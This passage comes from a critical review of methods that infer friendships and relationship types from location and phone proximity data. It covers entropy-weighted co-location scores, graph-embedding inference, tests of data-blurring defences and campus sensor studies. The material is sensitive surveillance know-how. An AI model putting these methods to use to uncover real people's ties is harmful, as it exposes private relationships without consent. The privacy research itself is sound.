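where c(ij,l) is how often the two were together at place l. Because e to the power of ln N is N, a co-location at a place with N equally frequent visitors counts 1/N. Suppose the library from the example has 2,000 readers who come equally often. The two strangers' 250 co-locations then add up to 250/2,000, or 0.125. If three people go equally often to the home where the friends met, the friends' two meetings add up to 2/3. The friends now score about five times higher than the strangers.

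Cranshaw's group had also tried dividing a pair's meetings at a place by all the meetings there. Pham and colleagues argue against this with the example of a couple who have been at home together 1,000 times and have had another couple over once. The visit is strong evidence that the guests know each other, but it would count for almost nothing because it is only 1 of 1,001 meetings. In the entropy-based score, Pham and colleagues give the visit a weight of 0.99, but they treat each couple as a single visitor. Counting all four people, as the formula requires, gives a weight of about 0.50, which is still 500 times the weight of an encounter in a café with 1,000 equally frequent customers.

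Location entropy counts only visitors who are in the data, so a café where three of the 500 customers use the app looks as private as a family home. It also makes the thin-wall error worse. A home has few visitors, so every night of false co-location between the two neighbours gets a high weight.

### Diversity

Friends also tend to meet in different places. Pham and colleagues measure this with *diversity*, which is the entropy of a pair's meeting places:

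$$D_{ij} = \exp\left(-\sum_{l} \frac{c_{ij,l}}{f_{ij}} \ln \frac{c_{ij,l}}{f_{ij}}\right)$$

Here f(ij) is the pair's total number of co-locations. Diversity can be read as the effective number of places a pair share. A pair who met once in each of five places, written (1,1,1,1,1), have a fifth of their meetings in each place and a diversity of exactly 5. A pair with (1,2,1,1) also met five times, but two fifths of their meetings were in one place. The sum is 1.332, and e to that power is about 3.8, slightly less than the four places they share. A pair with (4) met four times in one place and have a diversity of 1, the same as a pair who met there once.

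Another of their examples has two pairs and five places, of which places 1 and 5 are crowded.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings at places 1 to 5 | 10, 1, 0, 0, 9 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Total meetings | 20 | 12 |
| Diversity | 2.35 | 4.90 |
| Weighted frequency | 1.10 | 3.07 |

Plain counting favours pair A, who probably just go to the same two popular places. Both of the other measures favour pair B.

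The full method replaces this diversity with a more general version, which has an adjustable setting q:

$$D_{ij} = \left[\sum_{l} \left(\frac{c_{ij,l}}{f_{ij}}\right)^{q}\right]^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0 this is the number of different places where the two met, and as q approaches 1 it becomes the diversity in the table. Larger values of q give more weight to the places where a pair met most often. Precision was highest at q = 0.1 for all six levels of recall tested, and the same q was best in a repeat of the test on Brightkite, another check-in network. So the best version comes close to counting distinct places, as Crandall's team did on Flickr.

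Pham and colleagues' explanation of why a low q helps is less convincing. They say that at q = 0.5 the diversities of pairs A and B are 24.6 and 279.67, which would put the strangers far behind. But with only five places, the formula can't give more than 5. It gives about 2.6 and 4.9, so pair A looks slightly closer to pair B than before. The choice of q = 0.1 therefore depends on the experiments, not the worked example.

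The final score adds diversity and weighted frequency, each multiplied by a constant. To find the constants, the researchers used Gowalla check-ins from the western United States and the friendships among those users. For each pair they calculated a target strength from the friendship network, for instance with the Katz score, which counts the paths that connect two people through friends and gives short paths more weight. With the Katz score, the two constants were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.52. The researchers then tested the score in the eastern United States, on about 3.5 million check-ins and 95,725 users.

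Diversity alone gave 96.5% precision but low recall. Adding weighted frequency raised recall by a factor of 1.8, because one or two meetings in a quiet place could be enough to infer a relationship. The combined score reached 80% precision with 70% recall, or 70% precision with 82% recall. It beat Crandall's model and three other methods on both precision and recall.

The choice of pairs makes these numbers look better than they are. For the precision and recall tests, the researchers removed every pair who had coincided only once or never, since they considered it almost impossible to infer a friendship from so little. That is a reasonable limit for the method, but the 70% recall therefore doesn't count friends who never checked in together twice. Removing these pairs also excludes many strangers whom the method could have got wrong. Check-ins are also deliberate posts for friends to see,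 so two people who check in at the same bar at the same time may well have come together, while most of the strangers around them leave no record. Phones that log locations automatically record those strangers too.

Pham and colleagues also write that their model correctly predicts 88% of social strengths. That figure is an R² of 0.877, so the predicted strengths account for about 88% of the variation in the Katz scores. It isn't the share of pairs predicted correctly.

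Entropy weights places by a fixed rule, but a model can also learn the weights from pairs whose friendship status is already known. *Spatio-Temporal Prediction of Social Connections* (Yang and Züfle, 2017) gives every place and every time slot its own weight, multiplies the two for each meeting and adds up the results. It also includes how far the place is from each person's home. In one example, two people check in at the same Walmart after work, perhaps only because it is the one supermarket near their homes. On Foursquare check-ins from New York and Tokyo, this method predicted friendships better than counting meetings. But training requires a set of known friendships, and the weight learned for a particular restaurant in Tokyo is of no use in another city.

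### walk2friends

All these scores are zero for two people who never coincide, so they can't identify friends whose meetings left no record. Backes, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *walk2friends*, found that this is a common problem. Among Instagram users in three cities, about 30% of friends had no place in common in their check-ins, even at different times. For random pairs the share was more than half. Their method compares people's whole patterns of movement, so it can score any two people. It has four steps:

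1. **Draw a graph of people and places.** Each person and each place is a point. A line connects a person to every place where they have checked in, and its weight is the number of check-ins.
2. **Take random walks through the graph.** The program starts 20 walks from each person, each 100 points long. From a person, the walk moves to one of their places, with a probability proportional to their check-ins there. From a place, it moves to one of its visitors in the same way. If a woman has checked in eight times at a climbing hall and twice at a bakery, her walks go to the hall 80% of the time, then on to another climber, then to a place that this climber visits.
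3. **Turn each person into a list of numbers.** A small neural network called skip-gram, which researchers first used to learn the meanings of words, treats each walk as if it were a sentence. It gives every person and place a vector of 128 numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that points within ten positions of each other on a walk get similar vectors and randomly chosen points don't.
4. **Compare the vectors.** For two people with vectors a and b, the program calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction. If it exceeds a threshold, the program reports a tie.

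$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

In step 3, the network estimates the probability that two points n and v appear near each other on a walk as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_n \cdot \theta_v}}$$

where θ stands for the vectors. Two people who go to different places can still get similar vectors if other people connect those places. For example, many of the woman's fellow climbers may go to a bar that she has never visited, and this brings her vector closer to those of the bar's regulars.

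The method needs no known friendships, so it is useful to anyone who has location data but no friend lists. Backes and colleagues mention phone companies, credit card companies and intelligence agencies as examples.

They tested it on Instagram check-ins from 2015, for 44,371 people in New York, 30,679 in Los Angeles and 13,187 in London. Everyone had at least 20 check-ins, and two people counted as friends if they followed each other. They removed the 10% of accounts with the most followers, to exclude celebrities, and the 10% with the fewest, to exclude bots. The AUC was about 0.75 in London, the lowest of the three, and close to 0.8 in the two American cities. These AUCs were 13% to 20% better than the best of 14 earlier scores. For pairs with at least one place in common, the improvement fell to between 5% and 9%, and the next-best method was a simple score that used the entropy of the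 shared places.

For pairs with no place in common, the AUC was still about 0.7, while the best earlier methods scored close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The method also worked with fewer check-ins per person. In Los Angeles, its AUC was 0.75 when the minimum was five check-ins instead of 20.

The AUC figures come from tests with equal numbers of friend pairs and stranger pairs. New York's 44,371 users form almost a billion pairs, and less than 0.02% of those were friends. At the threshold that the researchers highlight for Los Angeles, the method found 80% of the friends but also labeled 34% of the strangers as friends. If someone scored every pair in a city at that rate, the false matches would far outnumber the real friendships.

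### Blurring, hiding and replacing records

In 2010 Kleinberg suggested protecting people by making the recorded times and places less precise. There was already reason to doubt that this would work, since Crandall had inferred social ties using 80 km cells and a time window of a whole day. Backes and colleagues tested the idea by replacing exact places with grid cells. The AUC barely changed with cells of about 50 metres, and the inference still worked well with cells of about 1 km. With cells of about 10 km, the AUC fell to around 0.6 in New York but only to around 0.7 in Los Angeles, where the places are further apart.

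They then tested three defences on the whole dataset. Hiding deletes a random share of the check-ins. Replacement moves a random share to other plausible places, chosen by a random walk from the user. Generalization gives only a grid cell and a category, such as "arts and entertainment". For generalization, they assumed that the attacker also knew how popular each place was and could guess which one the user had visited. They measured the usefulness of the altered data by how closely each person's distribution of visits matched the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

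| Change to the New York check-ins | AUC | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 1 |
| Hide 80% | just under 0.7 | |
| Replace 50% | just under 0.7 | |
| Hide 90% | 0.59 | |
| Replace 90% | 0.54 | |
| Cells of 1 km, detailed category | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Cells of 10 km, broad category | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Generalization did worst. With 1 km cells and a detailed category, the data lost much of its usefulness, but friendships were nearly as easy to find as before because the attacker still guessed the right place for 52% of the check-ins. Hiding and replacement protected about equally well for the same loss of usefulness. But getting the AUC below 0.7 would require deleting four fifths of the records or falsifying half of them, which few companies that sell location data would do voluntarily.

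### Newer neural methods

Since walk2friends, researchers have built larger neural networks that also learn from the order and timing of visits. The newest, *TraXion* (2026), first trains a general model on people's visit histories, without information about who knows whom, and then uses it for several tasks, including identifying friends.

The test sets were Foursquare data from Tokyo and Gowalla data from Stockholm and Austin. The main measure was average precision, which summarizes how well a method ranks real friends near the top of a list. The new model improved on the best earlier method by 0.021 in Tokyo, 0.065 in Stockholm and 0.039 in Austin. It also beat methods that learned from friendship networks, including USRC, which scored 0.87 in Tokyo and 0.90 in Austin. The entropy-based model of Pham and colleagues, by then 13 years old, scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on the three test sets.

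The methods have therefore improved, but it is hard to tell what a gain of a few points on this measure means in practice. One of the weaker methods scored about 0.5, the score expected from guessing when half of the test pairs are friends. The test sets probably had about that balance, as they did for walk2friends. *TraXion* concludes that co-located visits are enough to recover platform-level social ties, meaning links between users of the same app, which is a weaker claim than recovering who knows whom in a city.

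Other recent work uses more than location data. *Why Freeze the Encoder?* (2025) predicts friendships on Brightkite and Gowalla by training two networks together, one that reads each person's check-ins and one that passes information along known friendships. It is tested on friendships hidden during training. This is a realistic setting for a company that already has part of a social network and wants to fill in the rest. But a good score on this test doesn't show how much the locations contributed, because two people with many friends in common are likely to be friends wherever they go.

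### A shared tie or a similar life

walk2friends ignores the time of each visit. Someone who goes to a gym every morning and someone who goes there every evening get similar vectors, whether or not they have ever met. So the method measures how similar two people's lives are, and it works to the extent that friends live more similar lives than strangers do.

Taking time into account doesn't necessarily help. Backes and colleagues also tested versions of earlier scores that counted a shared place only if two people were there at roughly the same time. These versions did no better than those that counted any shared place, whatever the time, and one did worse. The result probably has more to do with check-in data than with friendship, because recorded meetings were rare even in their large dataset. Meetings would be far more common in data from phones that log locations all day.

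Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, give the clearest evidence of how much strangers' movements can resemble each other. They asked how well other people's records alone could predict a person's next location, and compared the records of friends with those of "non-social co-locators", people who often visited the same places within the same hour but weren't friends. In data from three check-in services, they identified friends from friend lists. In phone data from Rio de Janeiro, friends were people who had called each other regularly, and non-social co-locators had never called each other.

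On the check-in service Weeplaces, an ideal algorithm could predict the median user's next location up to 17% of the time from the records of their most informative friend. The top stranger's records gave 12%, and those of the top three strangers together gave 20%. On Gowalla it took seven or eight strangers to match the top friend, and in Rio one or two. Chen and colleagues estimate that a large enough group of strangers on Weeplaces could provide 85% of the predictive information in a person's own history, compared with 94% for friends.

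The predictions were almost as good when Chen and colleagues picked strangers who visited the same places up to 12 hours before or after the person, rather than at the same time. Accuracy depended on how many of the person's places the strangers also visited. Likely examples of such strangers are people who work for different companies in one building and parents who take their children to the same school.

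For 94% of the Weeplaces users, a group of friends still gave better predictions than an equally large group of strangers. Similar movement is therefore evidence of a tie, but some strangers also move very similarly. The result covers only people with at least ten friends and ten co-locators in the data, which left between 33 and 484 people per dataset. Some of the "strangers" were probably friends who had never connected on the app.

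The choice of strangers in a test is therefore important. Backes and colleagues compared friends with random strangers from the same city, most of whom presumably live and work in different neighbourhoods, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Even the grid with 10 km cells, which can show only which part of the city people spend time in, gave an AUC of around 0.7 in Los Angeles. The AUC would probably have been a good deal lower if the strangers had been pairs who lived on the same street and worked in the same district.

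One solution is to compare how often two people are co-located with how often their routines would bring them together by chance. Suppose two people each take the 8:10 bus on nine out of ten weekdays. If their choices are independent, they will both be on it on 81% of weekdays, or about 16 times in a month of 20 working days, so 16 co-locations are no evidence that they know each other. But if each of them spends two nights a year at the same distant campsite, they would be there on the same night by chance only about once in 90 years, so one shared night there is much stronger evidence that they know each other than a month of shared bus rides.

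One of the scores that Backes and colleagues tested used a similar idea, giving more weight to meetings at places that the two people rarely visit. It was also the one that got worse when it had to rely on recorded meetings. A method can't calculate a person's routine from a handful of check-ins, so this approach needs dense data. Even then, it can't remove everything that strangers share. For example, two parents who don't know each other may both go to the school's summer fair, which is a rare event for each of them and takes place on only one day a year.

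Another solution is to leave out the places where routines overlap most. *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties* (2026) uses GPS data from Cuebiq, a company that collects locations from about 15 million daily users in the United States. It records a co-location when two people stop within 30 metres of the same place, such as a shop or restaurant, and their stops overlap by at least five minutes. It excludes places in the small census areas around each person's home and workplace. This removes many chance co-locations between neighbours or colleagues, but it also removes those between real friends who meet near home or work. The study treats the remaining co-locations as opportunities for social interaction, not as observed friendships.

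## Tests against known friendships

Most of the scores in the previous section come from check-in apps, where one company's data supplied both the visits and the friend list, and the strangers were random people from the same city. Three studies ran a harder test on people who shared a campus, logging their phones for weeks or months and taking the list of ties from a separate record. One found 95% of the friendships, and another found as few as 11%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a friendship, how common friendships were in the group, and which data they held back for testing.

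### The study behind the 95% figure

The best-known result comes from *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (Eagle, Lazer and Pentland, 2009). For nine months, the phones of 94 people at one university recorded calls, the cell towers they used and any other phones within Bluetooth range. The participants also said in a survey who their friends were.

The researchers divided each pair's contact into two factors, which are scores that each combine several measures that tend to rise and fall together. The *in-role* factor covers contact that comes with being colleagues or classmates, such as sitting in the same building during working hours. The *extra-role* factor covers contact that those roles don't explain, on evenings and weekends and off campus. Extra-role contact correlated much more strongly with reported friendship (0.35) than in-role contact did (0.08),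 according to Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues (2018).

In 957 pairs, the two people agreed about whether they were friends. The method sorted these pairs as follows:

| | Each named the other | Neither named the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method reports a friendship | 21 | 34 | 55 |
| Method reports none | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| Total | 22 | 935 | 957 |

The 95% figure is the method's recall: it identified 21 of 22 known friendships. Ho wrote in *Scientific American* that the researchers could infer which contacts were friends "with 95 percent accuracy", which sounds as if nearly every inferred friendship was real.

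The method reported 67 friendships, but the two people had named each other in only 21 of those pairs, a precision of 31%. In another 34 pairs, neither person had named the other. The remaining 12 are missing from the table, so they were presumably pairs in which only one person had named the other. If these count as friends, precision rises to 49%, but recall would likely fall, because the method probably missed other one-sided friendships.

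Accuracy, by contrast, makes the method look useless. The method was right about 922 of the 957 pairs (96.3%), while a program that always answered "not friends" would have been right about 935 (97.7%) without ever finding a friend. That program's MCC is 0, compared with 0.59 for the method. Among the 55 pairs in the top row, 38% were friends, compared with 2.3% of all 957, so a pair that the method picked was about 17 times as likely to be friends as a random pair. The method is therefore much more helpful for deciding whom to ask about than for asserting that two particular people are friends.

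The test was also easy in several ways:

- Eagle's team tuned and checked the method on the same pairs. Malik and colleagues point out that it didn't use *cross-validation*, in which researchers repeatedly hide part of the data, fit the method to the rest and score it on the hidden part.
- The team averaged nine months of proximity to infer answers that the participants had given in the first month. An app that tries to work out who is friends with whom today doesn't have the next eight months of data.
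- The recall of 95% leaves out every pair who disagreed about their friendship, and these are presumably the hardest to classify.
- There were only 22 mutual friendships. One more miss would have lowered recall to 91%.

Malik and colleagues also cite a later model of the same data that combined phone records with other survey answers. The model explained 22% of the variation in reported friendships, and only 6% was due to the sensors.

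### Were the 34 pairs really strangers?

The sociologist jimi adams responded to this study in a 2010 letter titled "Distant friends, close strangers?" In his terms, the 34 pairs who hadn't named each other are close strangers, and the method is wrong about them.

Eagle and colleagues' first answer was that surveys miss real friendships, so some of the 34 pairs may have been friends after all. People do report their contacts inaccurately. In the 2009 study, participants' reports of their time near each other differed from the phone records, depending on how recent and memorable the contact was. Malik and colleagues mention a series of older experiments by Bernard, Killworth and Sailer in which people were poor at recalling whom they had interacted with.

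This seems to me too generous to the method if taken as an argument about friendship itself. People can easily misjudge how many hours they spent near a colleague, but whether they regard the colleague as a friend is not that kind of estimate. Both people in each of the 34 pairs would also have had to leave the other out.

Their second answer is stronger. The friendships they inferred from the phones predicted job satisfaction as well as the reported friendships did, so the inferred network measures something real. But two lists of friendships can predict the same outcome equally well without containing the same pairs, and job satisfaction may depend on spending time with people outside work, whether or not one calls them friends.

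In *Reply to Adams* (2010), Eagle, Pentland and colleagues agree with Adams that the research question should decide what counts as a tie. They also suggest that social influence may spread between people who don't think of themselves as connected, which a survey would not show. That is a good reason for research on influence or infection to include strangers who spend time near each other, but it doesn't support a claim that two named people know each other. Other researchers had claimed that Bluetooth and Wi-Fi sensors measure interaction, but Malik argues in his 2018 dissertation, *Bias and beyond in digital trace data*, that they measure proximity and co-location, and not necessarily interaction.

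### A thousand students in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen study had about ten times as many people as Eagle's and much denser records. Inferring friendships was also harder, because students are constantly near people they don't know. In February 2014, 72,570 pairs of students were near each other, or 37% of all possible pairs. Among students who made ordinary phone calls, only 0.6% of pairs called each other.

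Sapiezynski and colleagues described each pair with 16 numbers, or *features*, of three kinds:

- **Time together.** They counted the minutes two students spent together in total, on campus, off campus and at either student's home. They recognized the campus by the name of the university's Wi-Fi network, and took the router that a phone detected most often to be its owner's home. Two further versions gave each meeting a weight that depended on how many people or routers were around. If the weight is one divided by the number of people, a two-hour lecture with 100 people counts as 1.2 minutes, and half an hour of coffee among three people counts as 10.
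- **Regularity.** For each pair they calculated the entropy of the hours of the week in which the two met. Two students who meet only in the same four hours of lectures every week have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.4. Two who meet equally often in 20 different hours have ln 20, or 3.0. Friends should have higher values because no timetable brings them together. The entropy of a pair's meeting places, a relative of the diversity measure described earlier, and the typical time between meetings also belong to this group.
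- **Shared contacts.** They listed the people each student spent most time near and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two lists, as they had done with lists of Wi-Fi routers.

The researchers calculated every feature for all hours, weekday working hours and the remaining hours, giving 48 numbers per pair. They trained a random forest, a model in which many small decision trees vote, on some pairs and used it to predict ties between the others. They repeated this for every month and for four kinds of tie: Facebook friendship, Facebook comments, calls and text messages.

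The researchers conclude that they could reliably infer all four networks. They show the AUC and MCC for these tests only in a chart, without the numbers, so the results are hard to compare with other studies. The AUC was lower for Facebook friendship than for the other three ties, as one would expect, since it takes little to become friends on Facebook. Using more than one month of observations raised the AUC for calls in every month of the year.

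The signal of friendship remained strong even among students with the same major, who attend the same classes and may spend several hours a day near each other without being friends. This is the most reassuring result, because these students are a much better test than random people from the same city.

Time together in small groups outside working hours was by far the most important feature for predicting calls and texts, which fits Eagle's extra-role factor. Contact during working hours predicted Facebook ties better than contact at other times, and visits to each other's homes mattered little. Many Facebook friendships at a university are probably between people who met in class and seldom see each other anywhere else.

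Even a method with a good AUC would make many errors here, because only 0.6% of pairs are callers. The method from the first section's example (80% recall, 5% false positive rate) would be right about only 9% of the pairs it reported as callers.

Some of those errors would come from the ground truth, however. The study had no survey, so two close friends who used a different messaging app would count as strangers. Sapiezynski and colleagues say this makes their models look worse. They cite an earlier comparison of phone logs and reported friendships among 40 people, in which frequent communication indicated a strong tie but a lack of communication didn't indicate a weak one. The Facebook records also became less complete over the year because some students didn't renew their permission, which expired every three months.

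A pair's movements partly reveal which kind of tie they have. For each comparison, the researchers took pairs who used only one of the two channels and tried to predict which one from the same 48 features. The AUC was 0.71 for Facebook comments against calls and 0.66 for Facebook comments against texts. It was only 0.55, close to guessing, for calls against texts, probably because mostly the same pairs use both. So a model trained to find "friends" from one of these records learns something somewhat different from a model trained on another.

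### A fraternity and three ways to split the data

Malik and colleagues surveyed members of a fraternity at a university in the northeastern United States about their friendships. About 20 of the participants lived in the fraternity house, and the rest had to attend only one meeting a week. Over nine weeks, participants received up to three surveys that asked about every member of the fraternity. This is less ambiguous than asking people to list their friends, because a name missing from a list can mean either "not a friend" or "forgot to mention".

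Of the 48 men who answered at least one survey, only 20 answered all three. The researchers had enough data to use 830 of the 1,128 possible pairs. About 23% of the possible friendships existed, a far higher base rate than in the other two studies.

The phones' location data were worse than in Copenhagen and probably closer to what an ordinary app gets. To save battery, the researchers chose settings that on Android don't actively use GPS and have a nominal accuracy of only about 10 km, although many readings were accurate to within 10 metres. From these records they calculated 2,513 features per pair, describing how far apart the two phones were, how often they were within each of ten distances between 207 metres and 2 km, how long they stayed that close, and how much time passed before they were that close again. They calculated these features separately for mornings, afternoons, evenings,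 nights, weekdays and weekends.

What makes the study especially useful is that they tested the same method in three ways, which differ in what the software has seen before the test:

1. **Split by answer.** Each survey answer goes at random into the training data or the test data. This lets information leak from one to the other. Suppose Adam and Ben name each other as friends. That makes two answers, but the phones were the same distance apart whichever of the two one asks, so both answers come with identical features. If Adam's answer is in the training data and Ben's is in the test data, the software only has to recognize a row of numbers that it has already seen. The same thing happens, less exactly, when a pair's habits hardly change between two surveys.
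2. **Split by pair.** All answers about Adam and Ben, from both men and all surveys, go to the same side. The software now has to judge pairs that are new to it.
3. **Split by period.** The software learns from the first four weeks and the survey that followed them, then predicts the answers to the last survey from the later weeks. This is what an app would have to do, since it can learn only from the past.

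| | By answer | By pair | By period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Recall | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| False-positive rate | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 80.1% | 79.2% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy of always answering "not friends" | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| MCC | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The MCC falls by almost a third between the first column and the last, though the phones, the people and the method are the same. Precision hardly changes, and about two thirds of the reported friendships are real in every column. The drop comes from lower recall. When tested on a later period, the software found only one friendship in nine.

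Malik and colleagues describe the first result as 30% above a random baseline, but that figure refers to the MCC of 0.30, not to accuracy. The gain in accuracy over always answering "not friends" is under three percentage points. In the last column, it is about one point and only weakly significant (p = 0.09).

They then kept only the 19 features that were most stable in the first four weeks. This raised the MCC on the later period to 0.27, with a recall of 0.23 and a precision of 0.58. With thousands of features and only 830 pairs, the original model had probably learned many details specific to those four weeks. The MCC barely changed in the other two splits, falling to 0.29 with the split by answer and rising to 0.27 with the split by pair. Those two scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used some of the test answers to choose the features.

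Even the strictest of these splits is a fairly mild test. The third uses many of the same pairs for training and testing, and in the second Adam may appear in the training data with Carl and in the test data with Ben. None tests the method only on people who are absent from the training data, let alone on a different fraternity or city. The Copenhagen researchers ignored the direction of a tie and trained a separate model for each month, so their test is most like the split by pair. Neither study shows how well a method would work on a group that was not in its training data.

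The same three tests on close friendships gave similar results. Of the known friendships, 41% were close. The software identified these with an MCC of 0.33 when the researchers split the data by answer, 0.29 by pair and 0.18 by period.

### Why Eagle's pattern did not carry over

Malik and colleagues also tried to repeat Eagle's approach. When they averaged over the whole study, they found, much as he had, that mutual friends were clearly nearer to each other through the week than one-sided friends or pairs who weren't friends. But using this pattern to classify pairs didn't work.

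An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose friends spend an average of 16 hours a week near each other and other pairs spend 12, with a standard deviation of 4 hours in each group. The average over 200 friend pairs is then accurate to within about half an hour, so the two groups' averages are far apart on a chart. But if the software reports every pair with more than 18 hours, it finds only 31% of the friends and also reports 7% of the other pairs. With the fraternity's base rate, 43% of the reported friendships would be wrong. Averaging removes the variation between pairs and between weeks, but a classifier has to label each pair despite that variation.

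The two studies seem to agree about which hours matter. Malik and colleagues' selection most often kept measures of co-location at night. This looks more like a confirmation of Eagle's work than a contrast with it, because Eagle's extra-role factor consists of evenings, weekends and time off campus. Malik and colleagues present it as a contrast, saying that Eagle found daytime proximity informative.

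Precision was 69% in the fraternity and 31% in Eagle's study mostly because a larger share of the fraternity's pairs were friends, so the difference doesn't show that Malik and colleagues had the better method. If the fraternity method kept its recall of 21% and false-positive rate of 2.8% in a group where only 2.3% of pairs are friends, as in Eagle's 957 pairs, its precision would be about 15%. Eagle's method, with the rates in the table above, would reach about 88% in the fraternity. On these figures, Eagle's method is much better. How much of that advantage would remain on new data is unknown, though nine months of Bluetooth records should be a better source than four weeks of rough locations.

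### Friendships that begin or end

Ho reported that in some cases Eagle's data revealed a developing friendship months before people declared it. This is plausible, because proximity also causes friendship. Malik and colleagues describe a 1946 study of a housing complex at MIT where residents had been assigned to their homes at random. Those who lived close together or passed each other on the way home were more likely to become friends. Some pairs wrongly identified as friends in one month could therefore become friends later.

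Malik and colleagues tested whether co-location could reveal that a friendship had begun or ended, and it couldn't. Only 13% of the ties in the fraternity changed in either way between surveys. Their main type of model never predicted a change. A random forest reached a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.07 with the data split by answer and 0.03 with the data split by pair. With the split by answer, 17% of the changes it predicted were real, compared with 13% for random picks. When tested on the later period, it predicted no changes either.

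The researchers suspect that their features caused the problem, since each one summarizes four weeks and none measures how those weeks differ from the weeks before. That may be right, but the surveys were also small, and answers about friendship varied more from one survey to the next than answers about close friendship or advice did. Some of the apparent changes in friendship may have been people answering the same question differently on another day.

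### Two other comparisons with surveys

*Sensor-based proximity metrics for team research* compared Bluetooth detections with reported friendship in teams from three organizational settings. The strongest correlation, 0.52, came from counting every detection, however weak the signal, and accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in how people ranked. The correlation weakened as the researchers restricted the count to stronger signals, which should mean that two people were closer together. A strict limit probably excludes many real meetings along with the distant ones, because a human body or the angle of a phone can change the signal so much. The results also differed significantly between teams.

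*Building a healthier feed* (2022), which proposes a way to recommend posts from people with similar movements, tested whether friends visit the same places. It divided the map into cells and counted how many cells each pair of people had both visited. With small enough cells, this count predicted reported friendship almost as well as Bluetooth proximity did. Among people who were already friends, it predicted the strength of the friendship better than Bluetooth proximity did. So an analyst may be able to match the Bluetooth studies using location histories alone. However, both papers report how strongly the measures are correlated, but not how many of the inferred friendships would be wrong.

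### How many real ties leave a trace

The opposite question is how many people with a real tie ever appear together in the data. The answer sets an upper limit on the recall of any method that relies on meetings. For March 2014, Sapiezynski and colleagues give these shares:

| Tie between two students | Met at least once | Met off campus | Spent an hour or more together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends | 73% | 43% | 35% |
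| Facebook friends who comment on each other's content | 89% | 64% | 58% |
| Exchange text messages | 94% | 80% | 68% |
| Call each other | 93% | 80% | 71% |

A method that ignored pairs who spent less than an hour together in the month could find at most 71% of the callers and 35% of the Facebook friends. The data come from students at one university whose phones scanned for Wi-Fi every 15 seconds, so these limits would probably be lower almost anywhere else.

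*Interplay between Telecommunications and Face-to-Face Interactions* (Calabrese, Smoreda and colleagues, 2011) is the largest study of this question. It used a year of billing records from over one million phone customers in Portugal, with most of the analysis covering the 100,000 who called most. At least 93% of the pairs who called each other had used the same cell tower at some point in the year, but not necessarily at the same time, so they may not have met. Anyone who occasionally visits the centre of Lisbon will share a tower with a great many people. The study gives no comparable figure for pairs who never called each other, so the 93% figure isn't enough to tell how strongly a shared tower indicates a tie.

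Calabrese and colleagues also applied a stricter test, whether two people were in the same place at the same time. They counted only calls the two made to each other while both were connected to the same tower, and left out pairs who lived or worked in the same tower's area because they could call each other often without meeting. Of the remaining pairs, 38% were co-located at least once in the year, as were 69% of those who called each other at least once a month on average.

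These figures understate how many people met, because two friends who arrange dinner a day ahead and don't phone on the way leave no record. Still, the definition does seem to pick out real meetings. Pairs called each other more often just before and just after a co-location, and calls between co-located people were shorter, as one would expect if they were working out exactly where to meet.

The number of calls and the distance between two people's homes together explained 61% of the variation in how often they were co-located. Distance reduced co-locations about twice as steeply as it reduced calls and hardly affected the total time people spent on the phone. Friends who live far apart keep talking but meet less often, so a search for co-locations is most likely to miss them.

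## Relationship types, organizations and concealed ties

Most people who search location data want to know how two people are connected. An advertiser may want to know whether they are family, because people pay attention to what their relatives and friends buy. An investigator may want to know whether they work for the same organization. Software can guess the type of relationship because relatives, colleagues and friends tend to meet at different times and places.

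### Labelling a pair

The usual clues to the type of relationship are the time of day, the type of place, how long a meeting lasts and how many others are present. *Implications of Smartphone User Privacy Leakage from the Advertiser's Perspective* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that family members are usually at home together late at night and early in the morning, while classmates meet in classrooms during the day on weekdays. Its volunteers' meetings with friends were less regular. The table lists typical patterns, along with other people who would leave the same records.

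| Label | Typical pattern | Who else fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Family or couple | At one home at night and in the early morning | Flatmates; neighbours behind a thin wall |
| Colleagues | In one building during working hours | Staff of another firm in the building |
| Classmates | Long meetings in classrooms, at the same hours every week | Students in the room next door |
| Friends | Frequent meetings at irregular hours, in small groups, often in bars or at events | Regulars at the same bar |

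None of these clues separates a couple from a brother and sister who share a flat.

Software also has to know what kind of place each meeting happened at. Primault and colleagues describe a system called Placer, which sorts places into 14 categories such as home, work and shopping. It was right 73% of the time, mostly because homes and workplaces are the easiest to recognize. It did worse on other places, where friends often meet.

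The type of place is still informative. In *Group Colocation Behavior in Technological Social Networks*, Brown, Lathia and colleagues (2014) studied more than 2 million check-ins by over 100,000 Foursquare users in New York. They counted check-ins as joint when friends made them at the same venue within an hour of each other. Nightlife and arts venues' share of joint check-ins was more than 1.5 times their share of all check-ins. For homes, shops and transport, the ratio was below 0.7. The ratio for homes may be low because people prefer not to announce on Foursquare that they are at home.

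### A test on a Swiss campus

In *Inferring Social Ties in Academic Networks Using Short-Range Wireless Communications*, Bilogrevic, Huguenin and colleagues (2013) tested how well software can tell friends from classmates. They gave smartphones to 80 people, nearly all students, at the Swiss university EPFL and collected data for four months in 2011.

The researchers compared two kinds of snooper. The *insider*, for example a malicious app, can read which other phones each phone has detected. The *eavesdropper* has no access to the phones. It controls 37 Wi-Fi access points in six connected buildings, which pick up the messages that the phones send each other, and it estimates each phone's position from the signal strength. The eavesdropper's distances are less accurate, but it knows whether two people met in a classroom, a corridor or a public area. Both snoopers use the same procedure:

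1. **Find the encounters.** For the insider, two phones have an encounter if they exchange at least two messages within five minutes and the signal is strong enough to suggest a distance of at most 18 metres. If messages arrive at minutes 1, 3, 7 and 15, the encounter lasts from minute 1 to minute 7.
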